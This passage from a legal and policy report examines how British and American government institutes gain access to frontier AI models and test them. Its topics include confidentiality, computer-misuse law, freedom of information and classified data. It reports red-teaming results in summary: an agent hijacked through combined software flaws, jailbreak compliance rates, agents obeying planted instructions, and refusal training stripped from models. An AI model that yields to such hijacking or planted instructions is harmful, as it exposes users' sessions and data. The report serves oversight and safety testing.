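CAISI also depends on agreement. The statute behind its parent body, NIST, gives NIST a research and standards role, and NIST cannot order a company to submit a model. NIST presented its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024, as collaborative research and promised to work closely with the British institute in giving the companies feedback on safety. In 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to work with leading American developers, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). CAISI's tests look much like AISI's. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, and CAISI's team later attacked the released product. The team combined two software flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent and took over a user's session in about half its attempts. OpenAI fixed the problem within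 one business day. CAISI's advantage over AISI is that its government can use other laws, including export controls, to press companies based in the United States. Even so, President Trump's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI provides for an officially "voluntary" scheme, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

Japan, Canada and Singapore gave their institutes no power to demand models either. Japan's works through guidance and cooperation, although the agency that houses it has its own statute. Canada's is part of the federal industry department and funds much of its research through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research charity. Singapore's is part of a university, which makes it the furthest from the state. Australia has followed Britain in signing a memorandum. In April 2026 the Australian Government and Anthropic agreed on "technical exchanges" with the country's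 new safety institute. The memorandum is "not intended to have legal effect" and commits neither side to future arrangements (Australian Government, 2026).

These governments' legal position is about as weak as Britain's, yet in April 2026 AISI received Mythos and their institutes did not. Britain's access must therefore be partly due to what AISI offers the companies. AISI started early, pays for a large technical staff and works closely with CAISI. In 2024 its officials told Hersey that developers had come forward because the institute was "world leading".

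### Whether agreement goes deeper than an order

Ministers defend the arrangement by pointing to its results. Sandle's *Britain says it is open to AI regulation* reports that Narayan said in August 2026 that AISI had early access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that only the United States could match this. He said he cared more about protecting the public than about "obsessing only with the mechanism", but would consider regulation if the voluntary system stopped being enough.

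Defenders can also go further than Narayan did in that interview and argue that companies give willing partners more than they would give under an order. Officials drafting an order have to list what they want in advance, but testers often discover what they need only after they start, as AISI did when OpenAI built configurations around its early findings. Lawyers also tend to read orders narrowly, as BMW's did when the competition authority asked for its documents. And an engineer may speak more freely to a scientist who cannot fine the company.

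The 2025 accounts show that voluntary access can be very deep, but not that it was deep because it was voluntary. OpenAI concluded that continuing collaborations "can go deeper" than one-off tests before release, but a law could require either. Neither company had a compulsory test to compare with its own experience. Both were also describing work that helped them, because expert attackers, paid for by British taxpayers, were finding holes in their products before criminals could. The companies have less to gain from explaining how they train their models, and the New York Times reported that AISI learns nothing about that. It seems likely that the companies' interests explain much of the depth of access, and those interests would remain if the law changed. AISI officials told Hersey in 2024 that legislation would make it easier to work with more developers, and they were not worried that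 it would drive developers away.

Legal powers and willing cooperation also coexist in other fields. Rules require British banks to be open and cooperative with their regulators, and supervisors get much of their information from ordinary conversation. In the car-recycling case, Mercedes-Benz reported the cartel to the competition authority and escaped a fine. It had a reason to come forward because the authority could punish companies that did not.

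Critics mainly worry about reliability. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the company and the government disagree about a model's safety. Anthropic gave AISI unprotected models and live classifier scores in 2025, but kept Mythos 5.1 from it in September 2026. Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models as well. AISI regained access after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, conclude that it can no longer count on that access.

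An Act would help most against a company that decided on its own not to cooperate. It would help much less if the US government asked an American developer to wait, because the developer might well obey its own government over a British order. To address the fear that compulsion would damage AISI's relationships with developers, the committee proposes keeping AISI as a technical body and giving the legal powers to a separate regulator, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. That might preserve some of developers' current frankness with AISI. They would still wonder whether what they told AISI could reach the regulator, so Parliament would have to decide how much the two bodies could share.

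## Confidentiality, intellectual property and testing without consent

A developer that opens an unreleased model to officials gives them information that its competitors would pay for. The weights matter most, because anyone with a copy can run the model without having paid to train it. A training method can be nearly as valuable, since a rival that learned it could build a similar model. Details of the safeguards would mainly help attackers. The release date is also sensitive, because rivals could time their launches around it and investors in a listed company, such as Google's parent Alphabet, could trade on it.

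Testers also have reason to keep their questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train the model on them, and the score would then show only what the model had memorised. This can happen unintentionally if the prompts end up in a log that the company later uses for training. The AI Safety Institute (2024) said it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. However, a company may find it hard to check or reproduce a finding without seeing the whole test.

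### Confidence and trade secrets

English law protects much of this information through the duty of confidence, even if nobody signs an agreement. The usual test comes from the 1969 case *Coco v A N Clark (Engineers)*. The information must be confidential in character, the recipient must have received it in circumstances that imply a duty to keep it secret, and the recipient must have used or disclosed it without permission, normally to the owner's harm. An engineer's explanation of a safeguard to AISI's staff in a private meeting would probably meet the first two conditions. The duty also protects AISI's test questions if the developer sees them.

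Trade-secret law overlaps with this duty. Regulations made in 2018 to implement an EU directive define a trade secret as information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and whose holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Weights and training methods easily meet this definition. AISI's questions meet it less clearly because AISI sells nothing, so AISI would rely mainly on the duty of confidence to protect them. The requirement of reasonable steps gives developers a reason to insist on written terms. A company that showed its methods to a foreign government without such terms might later struggle to prove that it had protected them.

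If a file leaks, a court applying confidentiality or intellectual property law can award damages or forbid further use, but it cannot recover every copy. An American developer would also find it hard to sue the British government in American courts, which generally treat foreign states as immune. The developer therefore has good reason to keep the model's weights on its own servers, whatever the contract's terms.

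The duty of confidence also gives way to a strong enough public interest. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), two former employees of a company that made breath-testing machines for the police had given a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal allowed publication because a wrong reading could lead to a wrongful conviction. A tester who found a grave danger in a model about to go on sale could make a similar argument, though a court would ask whether telling a minister would have been enough. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a contract term, including one in a non-disclosure agreement, is void if it stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as reporting a crime or a danger to health and safety to an appropriate person.

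In practice, confidentiality depends mostly on signed agreements. According to a Bloomberg column that Mint carried in September 2026, AISI's staff have strict non-disclosure agreements, though they discuss their worries about new models privately. Outsiders cannot see what the companies and AISI have agreed. The memoranda that DSIT signed with OpenAI and Anthropic have no terms on secrecy, ownership or publication. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) adds only that both sides will follow data protection law and will not exchange personal data without a separate agreement.

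DSIT does include such terms in agreements with other partners. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) with the department's AI regulation team lets the London research institute keep its existing intellectual property and requires it to give officials information about the project on request. The institute had no frontier model to protect, so it gave up much less than a developer would under the same terms.

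### Who owns the results and who publishes them

Unless the parties agree otherwise, the Crown owns the copyright in reports and software that civil servants write, and the developer keeps its rights in the model. AISI has released a testing framework it built, called Inspect, for anyone to use, including the companies it tests. Ownership is harder to settle when the two sides' work is mixed. If AISI retrains a developer's model to remove its refusals, the altered weights come partly from AISI's work but mostly from the company's. A prompt that reliably defeats a safeguard is AISI's discovery, but it also reveals a weakness in the company's safeguard, and copyright doesn't protect a bare discovery. The parties therefore have to settle in the contract who may keep, reuse or destroy such material.

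Owning a report does not give the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the right to publish everything in it. In 2024 AISI aimed to publish a selection of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information, but it did not explain who would decide what was proprietary. Companies could use that power to hold back embarrassing results, but they might share less without it. Contracts for industry-funded medical research often give the sponsor some weeks to read a draft and ask for the removal of trade secrets, without letting it block the findings. AISI's 2024 account and the published memoranda do not specify whether its testing agreements work in the same way.

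The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* promises joint research publications. Anyone may also request the institute's files under freedom of information law, subject to its exemptions. By contrast, the AI Act itself imposes a duty of secrecy on the EU's AI Office.

### The arguments of 2024

In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that the companies that had agreed at Bletchley to testing wanted more detail, including how long the tests would take and what would happen if AISI found a fault. According to China Daily, the newspaper's unnamed sources said the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of the tests, and the companies urged AISI to work faster. According to MSPowerUser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*, the government replied that it would share findings "as appropriate" and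 expected developers to deal with any risks before launch. That answer left AISI free to keep its methods confidential. Google DeepMind said it was working with the institute, and OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

Three months later, the Commons science committee complained about access on the basis of suggestions that it had not confirmed. Computer Weekly quoted its caveat: "If true, this would undermine the delivery of the institute's mission". The committee asked the government to confirm which models AISI had tested, and published the reply in January 2025 as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). According to the law firm Wiggin, work was still continuing, more than a year after Bletchley, on access agreements for testing before and after release.

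Little else is public. The February report relied on anonymous sources, and the companies it named did not publicly explain their position. The summaries mention timing and consequences, but not whether the two sides also disagreed about secrecy, ownership or the right to publish.

### Testing a closed model without permission

A government without an agreement with the company can still open an ordinary account, but its staff must first accept the terms of use, which usually restrict the most informative tests. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid users to bypass its safety measures or try to reverse-engineer its models. Testers can ask the model hard chemistry questions, but they probably breach the contract if they try to jailbreak it.

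Breach of contract is not a crime, and a company would struggle to show that a few hundred jailbreak attempts had cost it much money. Its simplest response is to close the account, and OpenAI already bans suspicious accounts automatically. Officials could open new accounts under other names, but this would add deception to the breach of contract, which a minister might find hard to defend. The company can also change the model or its filters during a test without telling anyone.

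Criminal law is a more serious worry. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, using a computer to access programs or data, knowing that one has no authority to do so, is an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. A separate offence covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, with a maximum sentence of ten years in most cases. Both offences can apply to someone in Britain who attacks a computer in California. A good motive is no excuse, as Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group warned MPs in February 2026, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *CSR Bill a “golden opportunity” to reform CMA* (2026).

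Sending prompts from a paid account is authorised access, and it is probably still authorised when the prompt is a jailbreak, because the tester makes the model write something the company didn't want but does not open files closed to other customers. A prompt that tricked the model into revealing another customer's data, or into running commands on the company's servers, would be much closer to ordinary hacking.

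The number of prompts could also matter. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), the High Court considered the case of a teenager who had sent his former employer about five million emails. The judges held that a business with an email address consents to receive emails, but not a flood intended to disrupt its system. By that reasoning, thousands of automated prompts within an account's normal limits should be safe. A tester who used dozens of accounts to evade the limits would have a weaker claim to consent, particularly if the service slowed down for other users.

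American law applies to servers in the United States and is somewhat more forgiving. In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), a police officer took money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use. The US Supreme Court held that he did not break the main federal hacking statute, because he misused his access but did not exceed it. Breaking a chatbot's terms of use looks similar. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith.

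Britain has no equivalent protection. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, promised a legal defence for researchers in December 2025. In February 2026 two MPs proposed clauses that would have required a review of the Act, then withdrew them after ministers gave assurances, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*. In the King's Speech in May, the government promised to reform the Act.

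The defence may be very narrow. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports, citing people briefed on the plans, that it would cover only the scanning of internet-connected systems, and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw. It would protect only British nationals with a particular accreditation, which about 300 people hold, and they would have to do the work in person. AISI's testers attack safeguards with automated tools, so the defence would probably not help them. Being civil servants doesn't seem to protect them either, since the same sources said the government had acknowledged in meetings that the Act was constraining the police and the National Cyber Security Centre.

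The security plans that Narayan announced on 12 October 2026 don't appear to change any of this. According to Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, they include amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on loss of control over AI systems and on reporting serious incidents and near misses. A week later, the government tabled an amendment on how it learns from AI cyber incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Neither account mentions the Computer Misuse Act, and the Home Office had already assigned reform of that Act to a separate National Security Bill.

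Campaigners quoted in Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) list Australia, France, Germany and the United States among the countries that already protect researchers. Portugal changed its law in 2025 to protect people whose only aim is to find vulnerabilities, who report them immediately and who, within ten days of the repair, delete any data they obtained.

Section 50BA of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets a lawful user of a copy of a computer program observe, study or test how it works to find the ideas behind it, while doing something the licence allows, such as running it. Any contract term that forbids this is void. In *SAS Institute v World Programming*, a British company had bought a learning edition of a statistics package, studied its behaviour and written a competing product. The Court of Appeal held in 2013 that the seller could not rely on the licence's limits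 on the purpose of use to stop the study.

This right does little for someone testing a closed model. The customer sends prompts to a copy that stays on the company's servers, and so may not be a user of "a copy". Even if the right applied, the company could close the account, because section 50BA does not oblige it to keep serving a customer.

### Open weights

Most of these difficulties disappear when a developer publishes the weights. The tester can run the model on its own machines, without an account the developer could close or access to anyone else's computer. The licence usually gives permission in advance. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The right to observe, study and test a program also applies more clearly because the tester has a copy, although the courts have not settled whether weights count as a program in copyright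 law. The developer can hardly claim that weights it has published are a trade secret.

CAISI took advantage of this in 2025, when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. NIST mentioned no agreement with DeepSeek, and CAISI did not need one to run the tests.

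CAISI could also publish without negotiating over the text. Testers who work by agreement may soften what they publish to protect their relationship with the firm. CAISI had no such relationship with DeepSeek, but it was carrying out a presidential plan that called for evaluations of Chinese models. The results came out with a statement by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The measurements may be sound, but readers have reason to look closely at the choice of benchmarks and at how NIST presented the results.

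The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared open and closed models only on hacking. It reported a gap of four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Staff gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level, and the Chinese models were four or five months behind. The longer figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, in which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers asked again.

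AISI said it probably underestimated the open models slightly in this work because it had not tuned them for best performance. It also cautioned that the simulated networks had no active defenders and that results on hacking don't measure ability in biology.

Once a developer publishes a model, it can no longer monitor or ban users, and anyone with the file can often remove the model's training to refuse requests. AISI therefore measured how long defenders have before abilities now found only in closed models become freely available.

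The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which gave testers a brief chance to work before the release. AISI and CAISI released a joint assessment on 23 July. According to CAISI (2026), they ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted, and they based its overall score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which left a wide margin of error. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two strongest closed models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. CAISI did not state whether Moonshot had cooperated. The testers published their warning four days before the planned release, but neither government could make Moonshot act on it.

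Weights also come without the training data, the developer's own test results or any account of dangerous abilities that it found and tried to remove, which a tester could learn about from a cooperative company. Engineers in Hangzhou or Beijing have no duty to answer British officials' questions. The hosted chatbot may have filters that the downloaded model lacks, so officials who want to know what their citizens are using have to test both. Moonshot and DeepSeek could also keep their next models closed, and British testers would then have to open accounts again to test them.

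## Freedom of information laws and trade secrets held by testers

When an engineer explains a safeguard to AISI's staff, a government department may end up holding a record of it. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone in the world ask a department for information it holds, without giving a reason. The requester may be a journalist or a law firm acting for a rival developer. The department normally has 20 working days to answer. It cannot refuse just because it signed a non-disclosure agreement, since a public body cannot contract out of the Act. To refuse, it needs an exemption or another ground, such as the cost of searching.

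The Act covers only information that the department holds. When AISI tests a model through an API, a requester could ask for the prompts and answers AISI recorded, but not for the model. The Act probably doesn't cover a company report that officials read on the company's screen without copying, although it does cover their notes. Developers therefore have a reason, besides the risk of theft, to let testers view material without taking it away.

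### How the exemptions work

Some exemptions are absolute, so the department can refuse to release information without weighing the public interest. Under a qualified exemption, the department must release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Several exemptions also require the department to show that disclosure would cause a particular harm, or would be likely to.

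In *Department for Business and Trade v Information Commissioner* (2025), a majority of the UK Supreme Court allowed departments to add up the public interests behind several qualified exemptions before weighing them against disclosure. This matters for AISI because its reports would usually fall under more than one exemption.

A dissatisfied requester first asks the department to review its own decision and then complains to the Information Commissioner. Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point* explains that Parliament has legislated to replace the Commissioner with a board-run Information Commission. Either side can appeal the regulator's decision to the First-tier Tribunal, and then to higher courts on points of law. Ministers can veto some orders to disclose, as they did in 2012 after a tribunal ordered the release of a risk register for the government's health service reforms.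 The Supreme Court narrowed that power in 2015, when it ruled that a minister could not override a court merely because he disagreed with it.

Departments normally consult a company before releasing its information, but the company cannot veto the release. If a department decided to publish, the company would have to ask a court to intervene.

### A request for an unpublished report

Suppose a journalist asks for AISI's report on an unreleased model made by Alder, the hypothetical American developer with a London subsidiary. The report contains the model's scores, three jailbreaks that worked, and Alder's engineers' description of their safeguards. It ends with advice to ministers. The request goes to the Cabinet Office, which took over responsibility for AISI in July 2026, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

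The Cabinet Office might first refuse to say whether the report exists. The Freedom of Information Act allows this where a yes or no would itself reveal exempt information, and Alder's rivals could infer from a confirmation that a launch was near.

If the department does acknowledge the report, its first defence is section 41, which covers information given in confidence. The exemption is absolute, but it applies only if the department obtained the information from someone else and releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which that person could sue. The engineers' account of the safeguards fits these conditions well. The public interest still matters indirectly, because it can defeat a claim for breach of confidence, as it did in the breath-testing case.

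Section 41 probably does not cover AISI's own findings, because AISI produced them rather than obtaining them from someone else. The agreement under which AISI tested the model is probably not covered either. In *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), the council had refused to release its agreement with Ryanair over the use of the city's airport. The tribunal ordered disclosure because the council had not "obtained" terms that it had negotiated itself. AISI's testing agreements may therefore be easier to get than the trade secrets they protect.

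The Cabinet Office would rely on section 43 to withhold the findings. That section has separate exemptions for trade secrets and for information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests. Both exemptions are qualified, so a trade secret that falls outside section 41 does not have absolute protection. Competitors could plausibly exploit the scores of an unreleased model, but that harm shrinks once the model is on sale and outsiders can run similar tests.

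Two exemptions protect national security. Section 23 is absolute and covers information that comes from or relates to listed security bodies, including GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. AISI is not on the list, but a paragraph that GCHQ supplied would be exempt. Section 24 is qualified and covers any other information that the department must withhold to safeguard national security. A minister can certify that either exemption applies, and the certificate stands unless a tribunal quashes it.

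If AISI had tested the model jointly with CAISI, section 27 would also apply. This exemption, which is also qualified, protects relations with other states and information that a foreign government supplied in confidence. It makes it harder for a requester to obtain from the UK government what the US government has refused to release.

Section 35, also qualified, covers the making of government policy. It fits the advice to ministers better than a table of scores. Other qualified exemptions cover research that an authority is still carrying out and intends to publish, information that would help criminals, and information that would endanger people's safety. The last two would be strong grounds for withholding the jailbreaks.

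The exemptions apply to information rather than documents, so one secret paragraph does not justify withholding the whole report. Before the model's launch, the journalist would probably get nothing. A year after launch, the Cabinet Office would find it much harder to justify withholding the scores and general conclusions, though it could probably still withhold the jailbreaks and the engineers' explanations. Tribunals judge the public interest as it stood when the department refused, so the journalist would do better to make a new request than to pursue the old one.

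### What requesters have obtained

Nobody appears to have published the outcome of a British request for one of AISI's test reports, and neither the Commissioner nor a tribunal seems to have ruled on such a request. Someone did ask the culture department, which did not run AISI, for full copies of the government's access agreements, contracts and memoranda with 14 companies and organisations, including Anthropic. The department refused in October 2025 because finding the documents would exceed the Act's cost limit, according to the UK government's published reply. The limit for a central department is £600, or 24 hours of work at the official rate. A request to AISI's own department for one agreement with one developer would be much harder to refuse on that ground.

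Requests about AISI's administration have been more successful. In September 2024 a requester asked what criteria the institute was using to choose guests for an invitation-only safety conference in San Francisco and how much public money it would spend. DSIT's *Response* (2024) came a week later and disclosed part of the information. The requester complained that it had not fully answered the question about criteria, and DSIT's *FOI2024-00441* (2024) records a further disclosure in October.

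A freedom of information request can also show how little a government has done under an agreement. When the consultancy Valliance asked about the UK's memorandum with OpenAI, the technology department replied that it had run no trials under it, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026). The reply did not concern AISI's safety tests.

The government explains its reasons for secrecy most fully in DSIT's *Response* (2025) to a request about meetings between Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and organisations including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the competition authority. DSIT released some material and withheld the rest under seven exemptions. It argued that releasing details of how companies had developed their technologies would be likely to harm them commercially, and that partners who feared exposure would become reluctant to deal with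 the department. It also described a "mosaic effect", in which hostile readers combine harmless-looking disclosures with public information to find a company's weak points.

DSIT relied on section 43 rather than section 41 to protect the companies' information, perhaps because many of the documents were officials' own briefings and notes. It would have the same difficulty using section 41 for a report written by AISI. DSIT did not explain publicly how releasing particular documents would harm particular companies, although a department can give the Commissioner more detail in private.

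### The American and European rules

CAISI's files are subject to the US Freedom of Information Act, whose Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a person outside the federal government. For decades, most courts protected information that companies had to submit only if its release would cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v Argus Leader Media* (2019), which arose when a South Dakota newspaper asked how much each shop took in food stamps. The court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

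An unpublished account of safeguards that a developer gives CAISI under a promise of secrecy easily qualifies for Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act. The exemption has no public-interest test, so the account is better protected in the United States than in the United Kingdom, unless section 41 of the UK act covers it. A 2016 amendment requires US agencies to foresee some harm from disclosure before they withhold information, and judges have disagreed about what this adds to Exemption 4. The exemption fits an agency's own test results less well, but a separate law on cooperative research agreements lets federal laboratories keep some jointly produced results secret for up to five years. American companies also normally get notice before a release and can sue to stop it.

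The most relevant American dispute is over the rules for testing rather than the results. On 7 August 2026 the non-profit Protect Democracy Project requested the text of the government's "voluntary" framework for reviewing models before release (*Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight*, 2026), and it sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch was choosing, without any oversight from Congress or the public, which companies could release products.

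The government refused on 30 October to release information on the AI testing framework, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), citing the government's letter and index, reports that the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. They included the seven-page framework, which it withheld under the exemptions for classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and privileged internal discussion. It did not withhold the framework under Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

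Without freedom of information requests, the public depends on what an agency chooses to publish. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to stop issuing its model assessments while the government carried out that month's executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI still published its assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI the following month.

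The EU's Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents held by the Commission, which includes the AI Office. The right covers documents supplied by companies. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security or international relations. If disclosure would undermine commercial interests or investigations, it must refuse unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A requester who is refused can ask the Commission to reconsider, then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

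EU judges presume that releasing documents from some kinds of investigation, such as cartel cases, would do harm, so the Commission need not examine each one. They have not settled whether the same presumption covers the AI Office's files, or how the AI Act's duty of secrecy fits with the right of access. The AI Office would have a good argument for the presumption while an investigation was open.

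### What decided cases favour

Developers fear disclosure mainly because it is permanent and the requester may be a competitor. They can also stop cooperating, which would leave the public knowing even less. The case for disclosure is that British taxpayers pay for AISI's tests, and that a company may release a model after AISI has found a serious flaw in it. Semafor's *View* points out that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. It nonetheless has little objection to the American secrecy, because the tests give the government early knowledge of hacking abilities that it would want to keep private anyway. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from learning what the government can detect, but objects that researchers and journalists cannot check how consistently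 officials apply it.

Outside the United States, courts and tribunals have generally protected specific secrets and rejected broad claims of secrecy. In 2009 a British tribunal ordered the University of Central Lancashire to release teaching materials from a homeopathy degree because it was not persuaded that the university's business would suffer. Under similar rules for environmental information, another tribunal ordered Southwark Council in 2014 to disclose much of a property developer's assessment of a housing scheme, but let the developer keep its financial model secret.

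Drug regulation offers the closest parallel, since drug regulators also hold companies' unpublished test data. In 2012 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected Merck Frosst's attempt to block the release of records on the approval of an asthma drug. In *PTC Therapeutics v European Medicines Agency* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice allowed the release of a redacted clinical study report and required companies to explain concretely how disclosure would harm them. These rulings support publishing AISI's conclusions once a model is on sale, with the company's methods removed. But a drug company must hand over its data to sell the drug, whereas Alder could stop lending its models to AISI. A British tribunal might reasonably give that risk some weight, but would want evidence of it.

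Parliament could also leave a testing body outside the Freedom of Information Act, so that tribunals would not decide what it must disclose. It did this in 2022 when it created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. Ministers argued that a small agency should not spend its time answering information requests. Critics replied that DARPA, the American defence research agency that inspired ARIA, has to answer them.

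No minister or committee appears to have proposed the same for AISI. It falls under the Act because it is part of a government department, so Parliament would have to legislate to take it out. If Parliament gave a testing body compulsory powers, it could instead protect developers by forbidding the body to disclose what it collected. Section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act absolutely exempts information that another law forbids an authority to release. Ofcom is already under such a ban, and its officials commit a crime if they disclose a company's information without consent or a permitted purpose. Developers required to take tests could therefore have stronger legal protection for their secrets than those that now volunteer.

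## Classified information and security clearances in US–UK testing

Some tests depend on government secrets. To find out whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know whether its answers are correct, and the details that separate a working design from a failed one are classified. A confident wrong answer may only waste a terrorist's time, but a scientist without access to those details could not tell it from a right one. In 2023 the UK government gave this as a reason for creating AISI, arguing that only governments can run national security evaluations because the work needs "very sensitive knowledge".

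That argument is strongest for nuclear weapons. Scientists have published much of the chemistry and biology that worries testers, and the secret part is more likely to concern which methods work in practice or what a particular group is trying to do. In hacking, testers can build a realistic exercise without state secrets, but they may need an intelligence agency's help to judge whether hostile states already know about a flaw that a model has found.

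Secrecy also limits where a test can take place. If an official typed a classified question into an ordinary API, the question would end up on the company's servers. Even telling the company that an answer was right could reveal a secret. Testers therefore need the model inside a secure government system. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic, trying to draw dangerous nuclear information out of the company's models. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

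### The sharing agreements

Britain and the United States exchange classified information under a 1961 General Security Agreement. Neither government appears to have published it before the campaign group Privacy International obtained a copy through a lawsuit. The group's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) quotes its main terms. The government receiving information must protect it about as well as the sender does, use it only for the purpose given, and respect private rights in it, including trade secrets. It must not release the information to a third government without the sender's approval.

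Lawyers use the term "originator control" for the rule on third governments. If CAISI gave AISI a classified finding about a model, AISI could not pass it to Canada's institute without US consent. Some governments also apply the rule to their own oversight bodies, so a parliamentary committee might need US consent to read the finding. The agreement protects information that one government has chosen to share, but does not oblige either government to share anything.

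American agencies can mark intelligence "NOFORN", short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", which bars sharing it even with close allies. Other markings list the countries whose officials may read a document. An American and a British tester working on the same model may therefore have access to different files.

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 puts all data on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, whoever wrote it, in a legal category called "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. In theory, a model that worked out a correct design detail would be producing Restricted Data on a private company's server. The government relied on the same reading of the Act in 1979, when it sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article on the hydrogen bomb that the writer had put together from public sources. It won a temporary ban, then dropped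 the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on that reading.

Britain receives Restricted Data under the Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958, the most comprehensive agreement of its kind between the United States and any country, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). The agreement allows exchanges only for listed purposes, such as defence planning and assessing an enemy's nuclear capabilities. In the UK government's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024), the two governments agreed that these purposes include support for "nuclear threat reduction capabilities". Testing whether a chatbot could help a terrorist build a nuclear bomb seems to fit this description, though the governments did not mention AI. The change took effect on 14 November 2024, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The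 United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024).

The two governments must agree that an exchange is necessary, and the sender still applies its own internal checks. Both must also review anything either wants to publish based on the shared information, so AISI could not release the results of such a test by itself. The governments can settle disputes about what the agreement requires only by consulting each other.

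### Who can hold a clearance

A security clearance is a government's judgment that someone can be trusted with secrets up to a certain level, but holders also need a work reason to see a particular file. In the United States, a 1995 executive order normally limits clearances to citizens, although an agency may give a foreign expert limited access for a specific project. The Energy Department has a separate system for Restricted Data, where the higher clearance is called "Q".

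Britain does not generally require citizenship for security vetting, though departments can reserve particular posts for British nationals. The basic level for sensitive posts is the Counter-Terrorist Check. Regular access to Secret material requires a Security Check, and regular access to Top Secret material requires Developed Vetting, which includes a long personal interview. Vetting officers usually expect about five years' residence in Britain for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, so that they have a record to examine.

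Security clearance rules are awkward for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which competes for machine-learning researchers from all over the world. Its job advertisements have invited people of any nationality to apply, with a preference for those who could pass the Counter-Terrorist Check. A researcher who has just moved to London can attack a chatbot's safeguards but may wait years to see the intelligence that explains why a particular answer matters. In 2024, AISI also announced an office in San Francisco. Americans who join it do not gain access to US classified information, because a US agency would have to sponsor their clearance.

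British officials do not need an American clearance to read material that the United States has released to Britain. In a diplomatic note on defence exports, published by the UK government, the two countries recognised that employees with British clearances may see classified American defence technology under the 1961 agreement, so the United States relies on British vetting. It applies a separate nationality test to some unclassified technology, treating release to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export".

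### What the company can learn

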